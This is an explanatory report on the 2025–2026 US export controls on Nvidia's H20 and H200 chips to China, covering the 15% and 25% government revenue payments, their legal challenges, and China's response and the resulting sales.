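# The 2025 reversal of Nvidia H20 export limits and the 15% revenue-share deal

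## The H20 chip, the April 2025 license requirement and the July reversal

In April 2025 the United States government told Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for artificial intelligence, that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip for China to stay within earlier American limits. In July the government promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. In December 2025 the government also allowed licensed sales of the much stronger H200 to China, in exchange for a 25% payment.

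### The rules Nvidia designed around

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, contains billions of numbers called weights, and nearly all of its work is multiplying inputs by those weights and adding the results. Developers need chips first for training, which adjusts the weights using a huge amount of text, and then for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both happen in data centers where thousands of chips exchange data over fast links. A country short of chips can train fewer models and serve fewer users. This dependence on chips is the basis for compute governance, the idea of steering AI by controlling who gets the hardware.

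In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export rules and decides whether to grant licenses, which are government permissions for particular sales. BIS denies license applications by default under a "presumption of denial", but has no default decision under "case-by-case review".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered chips that had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link speed and notes that most license applications faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia responded by selling the A800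 and H800, near copies with slower links, in China until BIS restricted those too in October 2023, as Fierce Electronics reported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that chips under the old limits could train models almost as well as the restricted ones. Its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, therefore dropped the link-speed test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, and used two other numerical measures instead.

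Total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The doubling is there because the industry usually counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP is in practice the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

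Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's logic area in square millimeters, counting only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise get around a per-chip limit by ordering more, smaller chips.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, where the speed is 296 trillion. 3DTested's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* lists about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the H100, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, almost seven times as high.

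| Tier in the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density | The H20, at TPP 2,368 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, first test | 4,800 or more | any | Below the limit |
| Upper, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Escapes if its area is above 400 mm² |
| Lower, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Below the limit by 32 points |
| Lower, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Escapes if its area is above 740 mm² |

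Data-center chips in the upper tier needed a license for export to China, and applications were refused by default. Chips in the lower tier could be exported under an exception that required notifying BIS beforehand. To fall outside both tiers, the H20 needed a TPP below 2,400, spread over more than 740 square millimeters of logic. A large chip with many of its cores missing or switched off fits that description, and Wccftech, working from a benchmark entry, counted 78 core blocks in the H20 out of the 144 in the full design.

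All of this looks deliberate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis barely three weeks after BIS announced the rule. They reported that Nvidia already had samples and had placed the new chips right at the edge of both limits.

### What the limits left out

Neither number depends on memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the standard H100, and can move 4.0 terabytes per second between memory and processor. Its link to other chips runs at 900 gigabytes per second, 1.5 times the threshold BIS used in 2022 and then dropped.

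Memory matters so much because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one. The weights are far too large to keep inside the processor. Each token also depends on the one before, so the chip cannot start on the next until it has finished the last.

A model with 13 billion 16-bit weights takes up 26 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, so it needs 6.5 milliseconds to read all the weights. The calculation takes two operations per weight, or 26 billion in total, which the H20 finishes in under 0.2 milliseconds. The processor is idle for the rest of the time. A processor seven times as fast would therefore save less than 0.2 milliseconds, and only faster memory would shorten the 6.5 milliseconds spent reading the weights.

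Operators ease this constraint by answering many users together, since one reading of the weights can then serve a token to each. By the same rough calculation, which ignores the memory and bandwidth needed for the data a model stores about each conversation, computation on the H20 takes as long as reading the weights at about 37 simultaneous users. Beyond that number, the chip's weak processor limits its speed. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* accordingly limits one of the chip's advantages over the H100, a 25% shorter wait between tokens, to when it handles few requests at once. It also credits the H20 with 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak.

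When a chip reads a prompt, all the words are available from the start, so it can process them in parallel with a single pass through the weights. A 1,000-token prompt needs 26 trillion operations on the same model, which takes the H20 about 0.18 seconds and the H100 about 0.03. Training also processes long stretches of text in parallel. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), processing speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference.

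In a test described by BestHub, a technology site, the H20 was about 10% faster than the H100 on average. It took longer to produce its first token but generated the rest faster. The test used only one chip and a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, handling 16 requests at a time. The more common figure of 20% appeared in Patel and colleagues' article before the H20 entered mass production, and later sources may be repeating it.

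BIS had written its rule about training chips, which left Nvidia able to sell China a chip that was good at inference. This gap mattered less in 2023 than it did later. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, pointed out that by 2025 developers were using inference to generate training data, to run reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and reward) and to let models reason at length before answering. By then BIS had also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind that AI chips use, but the restriction covered only memory shipped as a separate part, so it could still be exported inside an H20.

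### Orders ahead of the restriction

Chinese companies bought H20s while they could. By the spring of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over $16 billion worth, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the government to block the orders. By its count, they covered 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double the stock of H20s already in China. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei had similarly stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after plans to restrict it leaked almost six months before the December 2024 rule.

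The institute also argued that the orders were probably already illegal. A separate US rule requires a license to export even less powerful chips if they will go into a "supercomputer" in China, which the regulations define by computing power. The institute calculated that to stay under that threshold, buyers would have to spread the chips across about 500 data centers, with fewer than about 2,700 in each, which makes little commercial sense. It added that Tencent said it had trained a large model on H20s, which would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to be legal. This is a reasonable inference from scale, but it does not show that any buyer had built a supercomputer.

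### The April notice and its cost

On April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to other countries under an American arms embargo, or to any company with its headquarters or parent in one of those places. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future." Nvidia disclosed the requirement in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on April 15.

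The restriction also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." The 2023 thresholds had ignored both properties, and the new restriction used the H20 as the benchmark instead of setting numerical limits. The Commerce Department confirmed that the restriction applied to AMD's counterpart, the MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

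Officials told Nvidia the reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress later wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia described only a risk in its filing.

The news surprised people who had followed the press coverage. Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s* mentions mistaken reports from just before the filing that the administration had dropped the idea of new curbs after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club.

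In the filing, Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company told investors that it had no other customers for the H20 and that the government had allowed no grace period to sell existing inventory. The charge for the quarter ending April 27 was $4.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that it was lower than the maximum because Nvidia reused some materials.

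Nvidia (2025) also reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue for the quarter, all from before April 9, and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, according to another report by Fortune (2025). These sums can't simply be added to the charge, because part of the charge is the cost of making the chips that Nvidia then failed to sell. The three revenue figures total $15.1 billion, which makes the think tank's estimate of $16 billion in orders look plausible.

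### From Geneva to the first licenses

American and Chinese officials negotiated over trade in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London talks, the United States announced that it would lift certain export controls and China would ease its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June whether advanced chips were part of the deal. He denied any "quid pro quo" and said the administration had tightened chip controls, citing the restriction on the H20.

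On July 2 the Commerce Department lifted its license requirement on chip-design software for China, S&P Global reported. Huang met Trump in the days before July 14, and Nvidia made the meeting public, describing it in terms of jobs, domestic manufacturing and American leadership in AI. On July 14, Nvidia itself announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted." Huang repeated the news on China's state television network CGTN, according to Fortune (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said he would ask the Commerce Department to clarify Nvidia's statement.

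On July 15, Bessent told Bloomberg TV that the H20 control had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London," which was hard to reconcile with what he had told Congress in June. When the interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, he called it all "part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports both the June and July remarks.

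He also argued in the same interview that Huawei and other Chinese firms already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only cost Nvidia sales. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip" and said the decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

Two senior officials said on the record that the reversal was tied to the trade talks, but their statements left unclear when that link arose. In April the government had cited supercomputers and described the restriction as indefinite. That does not suggest a bargaining position, though the restriction could have become one by May. The link mattered beyond the H20 because the US government had historically kept national security controls out of trade negotiations, especially those with China.

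Nvidia still had to wait for licenses, which the Commerce Department began issuing on August 8, according to the news site Digital Pakistan. The site also cites two unnamed sources for a meeting between Huang and Trump. Both details are less certain than the April dates, which Nvidia gave in a securities filing. By August 12, an American official who asked for anonymity had described the other half of the arrangement, under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

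## The 15% payment: terms, legality and what was collected

### The terms

Trump and Huang negotiated the 15% payment themselves, and AMD agreed to the same terms for the MI308. Neither the companies nor the government published a contract. The public never learned whether "revenue" meant the full invoice price, when payment was due, which office would collect it or how long the arrangement would last.

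In a quarterly filing later that August, Nvidia wrote that officials expected the government to receive 15%, but that it had published no regulation codifying the requirement. A BIS official said that the payment was not a condition in the licenses either. Trump, however, had said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something." Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, cites that remark in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) as evidence that the licenses depended on the money.

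Nvidia had expected about $7.1 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 27, 2025, including the chips it could not ship. A 15% payment on those sales would have been roughly $1.1 billion.

A 15% share of revenue is a larger share of profit. If a chip costs half its sale price to make, $15 of every $100 in sales is 30% of the $50 gross profit. Dong notes that Nvidia acknowledged it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the charge to its customers. Nvidia still had good reason to accept, because the H20 had no other buyers and receiving 85% of the price was far better than leaving the chips unsold.

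### What the government received

There is no good evidence that Nvidia ever paid the 15%. It reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter from late July to late October 2025. Even if all of those chips went to China under a license, the payment would have been about $7.5 million, less than 1% of the sum that the earlier sales figures implied.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also seems to have objected. He gave House investigators a closed-door interview on December 2, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Teter considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter The Intellectualist,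 adds Meeks's claim that Teter had warned Nvidia there was no legal or constitutional basis for transferring profits directly to the government. This is a second-hand account from a politician who opposes the deal, but it fits what Huang told the same investigators a day earlier. According to the summary in BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Huang called the demand for a revenue share unusual and said Nvidia would comply if the government enacted it properly and applied it to the whole industry, which the government never did for the 15%.

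AMD had more revenue to pay from. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last three months of 2025, and 15% of that is about $58 million. In December 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was prepared to pay. It remains unclear whether AMD sent any of the money to the Treasury, but if the 15% deal raised anything, it more likely came from AMD.

### Two accounts of the bargaining

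Trump said in August 2025 that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. Huang gave different numbers under oath on December 1, 2026, in an interview with the leaders of two House committees. The committees published the transcript three days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). "President Trump started at 50 percent," Huang said. He thought that was too high and suggested 15%, "and then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that."

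*Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), a Newsweek article, presents this as the negotiation over the H200. Huang doesn't name a chip in the quoted remarks, but 25% is the rate for the H200 and never applied to the H20. Meeks also tied the 50% demand to the H200, according to *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia’s China Chip Sales* (Davis, 2026), a newsletter item that relays a report in The New Republic. On this reading, the two men were describing separate negotiations some months apart, and both could be right. Huang's counteroffer of 15% would have been the rate he had already accepted for the H20.

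Huang said that he suggested 15%, not that Trump agreed to it, which suggests he was not conflating the August negotiation, which ended at 15%, with the December one, which ended at 25%. If he was, his opening figure of 50% would contradict Trump's 20%.

In both accounts, the president personally haggled over a percentage. Neither man explained the rate in terms of what it costs BIS to review a license or how much risk a chip poses, which matters for the legal arguments below. Huang also told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25% on its newer Blackwell chips.

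### How the 25% charge works

Trump announced the H200 arrangement in December 2025. He said the government would receive 25%, without specifying 25% of what, and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. Two documents provided the details in January 2026. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, analyzes both.

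A BIS rule of January 15 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. In return, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm that they do not exceed the permitted specifications. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the chips now have to go to the United States before they can go to China.

The other is a proclamation, signed by Trump the day before, that puts a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the United States. It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial uses, and the Commerce Secretary can exempt other domestic uses. These exemptions leave little to tax except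 chips on their way to China.

| | 15% payment | 25% charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20 and MI308 | H200, MI325X and similar |
| Published legal basis | None | Presidential proclamation, alongside a BIS rule |
| Charged on | Revenue from sales in China | Value of the chips entering the United States |
| Route of the chips | From Taiwan without a required stop in the United States | From Taiwan through the United States |

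The new tariff mechanism also pays the government earlier than a share of revenue would. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, before Chinese authorities have decided whether to let them in, rather than after a Chinese customer has bought them.

According to Meeks, the administration devised the tariff after Teter's warning about direct payments. CRS cites press reports that the testing requirement is widely seen as a way for the government to collect the fee. If so, the government is sending chips across the Pacific and back largely to make the payment easier to defend in court. Whether it is easier to defend depends on which objection a court considers.

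### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law under which BIS issues licenses, prohibits the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a license. Dong argues that a percentage of sales revenue is a fee, and that the companies owed it in connection with their applications because it applied to exactly the sales the licenses allowed.

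The government's best reply for the H20 relies on the BIS official's statement. If the licenses contained no payment condition, BIS charged nobody for an application, and a company owed money only later, when it sold a chip. A court that read the words narrowly could accept this. But the government's claim to the money weakens as the licenses depend less on the payment. If Nvidia was free to keep its revenue, the 15% was a donation, which is hard to believe given Trump's own description.

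For the H200, the government can point out that the money comes from a tariff under a different law and that the BIS rule does not mention the tariff. Dong answers that the government has only moved collection from licensing to customs. CRS, more cautiously, observes that the phrase "in connection with" arguably covers fees that the government imposes under another statute, and that the proclamation and the rule appeared together and seem designed to work together. Defenders could respond that the tariff and the licenses do not cover exactly the same chips, since the tariff might fall on some chips that stay in the United States and would not fall on chips made there and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban.

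A court would first have to agree to hear the case. ECRA shields BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. Dong relies on an exception that allows suits against an agency that plainly exceeds its powers by violating a clear and specific prohibition. Plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS failed to identify such a prohibition, but Dong thinks section 4815(c) is one. The government might also ask judges to defer to it on national security. Dong responds that the lawsuit would contest only the payment, not BIS's technical judgment about which chips are safe to sell.

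### Congress's power to tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to levy taxes. An agency can charge a fee for a service if Congress has authorized it, but the Supreme Court distinguished such fees from taxes in *National Cable Television Association v. United States*. A fee covers the cost of a specific service, while a tax raises general revenue. Reviewing H20 applications costs BIS less than a billion dollars a quarter, and Trump said he wanted the money for the country. By that standard, the 15% payment looks like a tax, and Congress did not pass it.

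Nvidia and AMD's consent is weak evidence that the payment was not a tax. People do not normally agree to their taxes, but only the government could permit these sales, and the companies had little real choice when refusing to pay meant losing the Chinese market.

The 25% tariff has a stronger legal basis because it rests on a statute, Section 232. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allows the president to charge license fees on imports. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does. That decision, issued a few weeks after Dong's article, helps the government's general argument that Section 232 permits tariffs.

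It does not settle whether Section 232 permits this tariff. The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. The chips still subject to the tariff enter the country only because BIS requires it. CRS notes that a court might see the scheme as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", whereas the law allows imposing tariffs to adjust imports. It also points out that the administration first announced a payment arrangement four months before the Commerce Secretary's report on chip imports, which is supposed to justify the tariff. As of March 2026, the government did not appear to have released that report.

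Defenders respond that a company could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, so the tariff encourages domestic production, a legitimate purpose under Section 232. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under this law, though CRS says a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may have reduced it.

### The Export Clause

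Another objection rests on the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." Congress could remove the other two objections by repealing the fee ban or authorizing the charge, but it cannot remove this one because it has no power to tax exports.

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. It struck down taxes on marine insurance for export voyages and on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, because every export needs one. But it allowed an income tax on a company that mainly exported, because that tax applied to all companies alike. The government may also charge exporters a user fee that fairly matches the services they receive. A fee based on the value of the goods usually fails that test, and both the 15% and 25% payments are based on value.

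For the H20, the government has a strong reply. The chips are made in Taiwan and ship from there, so they are arguably not exported "from any State." Dong concedes that some cases support this reading of the clause, though the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question. Of the three objections to the August deal, the government had the best chance of defeating this one.

The H200 arrangement loses that advantage because the chips enter the United States for testing before going to China, so they are exported from a state in the ordinary sense. The government can still argue that it taxes their import rather than their export, and that the tariffed chips and the exported chips are not exactly the same. CRS weighs that argument against the Supreme Court's test of whether a tax falls on goods "because of their intended exportation." If the tariff applies only to chips bound for China,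 it probably does. Neither Dong nor CRS calls the outcome certain.

The January mechanism fixes the most obvious defect of the August deal, that no published law or rule supported the payment. It also makes the fee argument somewhat harder for challengers to make, but the Export Clause argument considerably easier.

### Who could sue

To challenge the payment in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling would remedy. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs because they bear the charge. But according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), they might not want to win, because the government could respond by refusing the export licenses.

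Dong proposes many others. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei face new competition from Nvidia. Cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers could lose business. American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips, and American buyers may wait longer or pay more when Chinese orders use up the supply. She argues that the government would not have issued the licenses without the payments, so harm from the licenses is also harm from the payments.

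Nvidia's competitors could end up worse off if they sued over the charge and won. If a court voided the charge but the government let the licenses stand, Nvidia could sell to China more cheaply than before. The competitors would have to persuade the court that if the payments are invalid, the licenses are too.

States avoid this problem because the payment itself costs them money. Most states tax a corporation on its net income multiplied by the share of its sales made in the state, so a federal charge that lowers Nvidia's income also lowers its state tax. For example, a $1.1 billion payment would cost a state with a 9% tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales about $10 million. The Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as an injury. On the sales Nvidia reported, though, the loss from the 15% deal would be well under $100,000. A state would also have to show that Nvidia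 had paid or was about to.

In its March 2026 analysis, CRS mentioned one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders had filed against the company in Delaware in January. They argued that ECRA prohibits the payments but asked the court only for access to company records. CRS concluded that if no one with standing brings a challenge, Congress's response may decide in practice whether a president can make such deals.

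## China's response and what was actually sold

The 15% payment raised little or nothing because Chinese companies bought almost no H20s after the United States licensed the sales. The Chinese government discouraged purchases without publishing a ban. It took a few formal steps in public, but outsiders know of its private instructions to companies only through press reports.

### Public steps and private instructions

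On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that licenses were coming, China's internet and data security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets an outsider monitor or control a device. The CAC cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. The summons required Nvidia to provide explanations and documents but did not prohibit sales, and the CAC published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the H20 had one. Nvidia (2026) later told investors that the public questioning had discouraged customers.

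By mid-August, Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the H20. Bloomberg reported on August 12 that they had sent notices discouraging its use, most firmly for government and national security work. The Financial Times later named the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry as the agencies behind the guidance. None of them published an order, but Chinese companies tend to follow informal guidance because they need licenses and approvals from the same agencies.

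China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, took the next public step. China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on conditions that included fair treatment of Chinese customers. On September 15, 2025, the regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering China degraded products. Nvidia had done so to comply with American export controls, and could face a Chinese penalty for it. The regulator still described the finding as preliminary in August 2026.

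That same week, the CAC privately told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. The chip needed no American license and was not part of the August deal, so the 15% payment cannot explain why China rejected it.

The newspaper reported in October that customs officers had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips and later also to catch smuggled chips. In November, Reuters reported guidance that data centers with any state funding should use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Both measures went further than the August guidance, and the government again published neither.

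China's government has published an action plan that endorses standards for how much computing a data center chip does per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would score badly on the second measure because its processor is slow and its memory is fast. Nvidia warned investors that China could apply the plan in a way that effectively excludes its products.

### H20 sales after licensing

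On its August 2025 earnings call, reposted by AlphaStreet, Nvidia told investors that a few Chinese customers had received licenses but it had shipped nothing under them. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

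| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| July 27, 2025 | H20 | None |
| October 26, 2025 | H20 | At most about $50 million |
| January 25, 2026 | H20 | Nvidia's forecast assumed none |
| April 26, 2026 | H200 | Nvidia's forecast assumed none |
| July 26, 2026 | H200 | Less than 1% of $89.0 billion in data center revenue, so under $890 million |
| October 25, 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion |

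Nvidia found a buyer for some of the leftover H20s, although it had told investors in May that the chip had no other customers. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025) reported that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Sales had been $4.6 billion the quarter before, so about $600 million remained, all of it outside China. Nvidia had already written off some of those chips, and selling them improved its results by $180 million, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. A year later, Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory because the Chinese government restricted the sales.

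### The H200 as a second test

The H20 was a weak chip, so Chinese companies might have rejected it for commercial reasons. The H200 is a better test because it matches the H100's processing speed, which is almost seven times the H20's. If quality had been the only objection to the H20, Chinese companies should have rushed to buy the H200.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released the government's license records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent,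 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

Together, those four companies account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, but the records cover chips that BIS approved, and far fewer arrived. By May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified that shipments had begun but there had been "very few."

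The Chinese government relaxed its position somewhat in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported the first H200 deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China decided on each import separately and that most of a company's American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

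By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales from late April to late October were less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 per chip if it had sold all 600,000. But a procurement notice cited in EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) priced an H200 at 437,350 yuan, about $65,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold, or many came from other sellers, or the count is too high. At an assumed $30,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy about 110,000 chips, an eighth of the number BIS had approved by May.

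Even so, the $2.4 billion in the last quarter was more than half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in its final quarter before the April 2025 restriction. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, told investors on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had included none in its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia repeated a few days later that it had stopped shipping the chips, and it had not announced a resumption by early December.

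Nvidia's halt of H200 sales to China is weak evidence about what the Chinese government wanted. Blocked imports would be enough reason to stop shipping, but there were other reasons. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the United States had issued new export rules the day before the announcement, and that Nvidia had just created a board committee to oversee export controls and national security. Allegations about Huang's private life had also increased political scrutiny of the company's business in China.

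### What China could use instead

China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Estimates of its output vary widely, partly because some are for finished chips and others are for dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Huawei's leading chip, the 910C, contains two dies. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole line. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's total AI chip output for 2026 would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. These were forecasts, and they leave out China's smaller chipmakers.

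The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, more than five times as many as the H20 but about a fifth fewer than the H200. Its memory is slower than that of either Nvidia chip, and developers who switch from Nvidia have to adapt their software. Still, according to an August 2026 headline in Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026), the AI company Zhipu used only domestic chips to run a new model during its test period. Running a model, known as inference, is generally easier to move to unfamiliar chips than training one.

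Prices suggest that domestic supply fell well short of demand. EconoTimes reported that by late October 2026, a server with eight H200s was quoted in mainland China at about triple the price of a year earlier. Sellers rarely triple their prices when customers have good alternatives, though the quote does not prove that any servers sold at that price.

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips outside China. The American license requirement applies to Chinese companies even when they buy chips abroad, but if a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents out time on them, no chip goes to a Chinese company. Congress has considered closing this route with the Remote Access Security Act, which could prohibit cloud services for companies with a Chinese parent. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers.

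Most of Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies appear to fall outside the licensed trade. In the quarter to July 2026, direct customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products. Licensed H200s made up less than $0.9 billion of that, leaving at least $7 billion. Gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still ship to China, cannot account for most of the remainder, because the division that sells them took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. The rest probably includes networking equipment, as well as servers that Chinese-owned manufacturers build for customers elsewhere. Nvidia cautions that the final user may be in a different country from the direct customer, so the figure does not measure how much computing Chinese companies do abroad.

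Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction. The House committee said Nvidia's license applications included requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales, but it did not say that any of those firms had smuggled chips.

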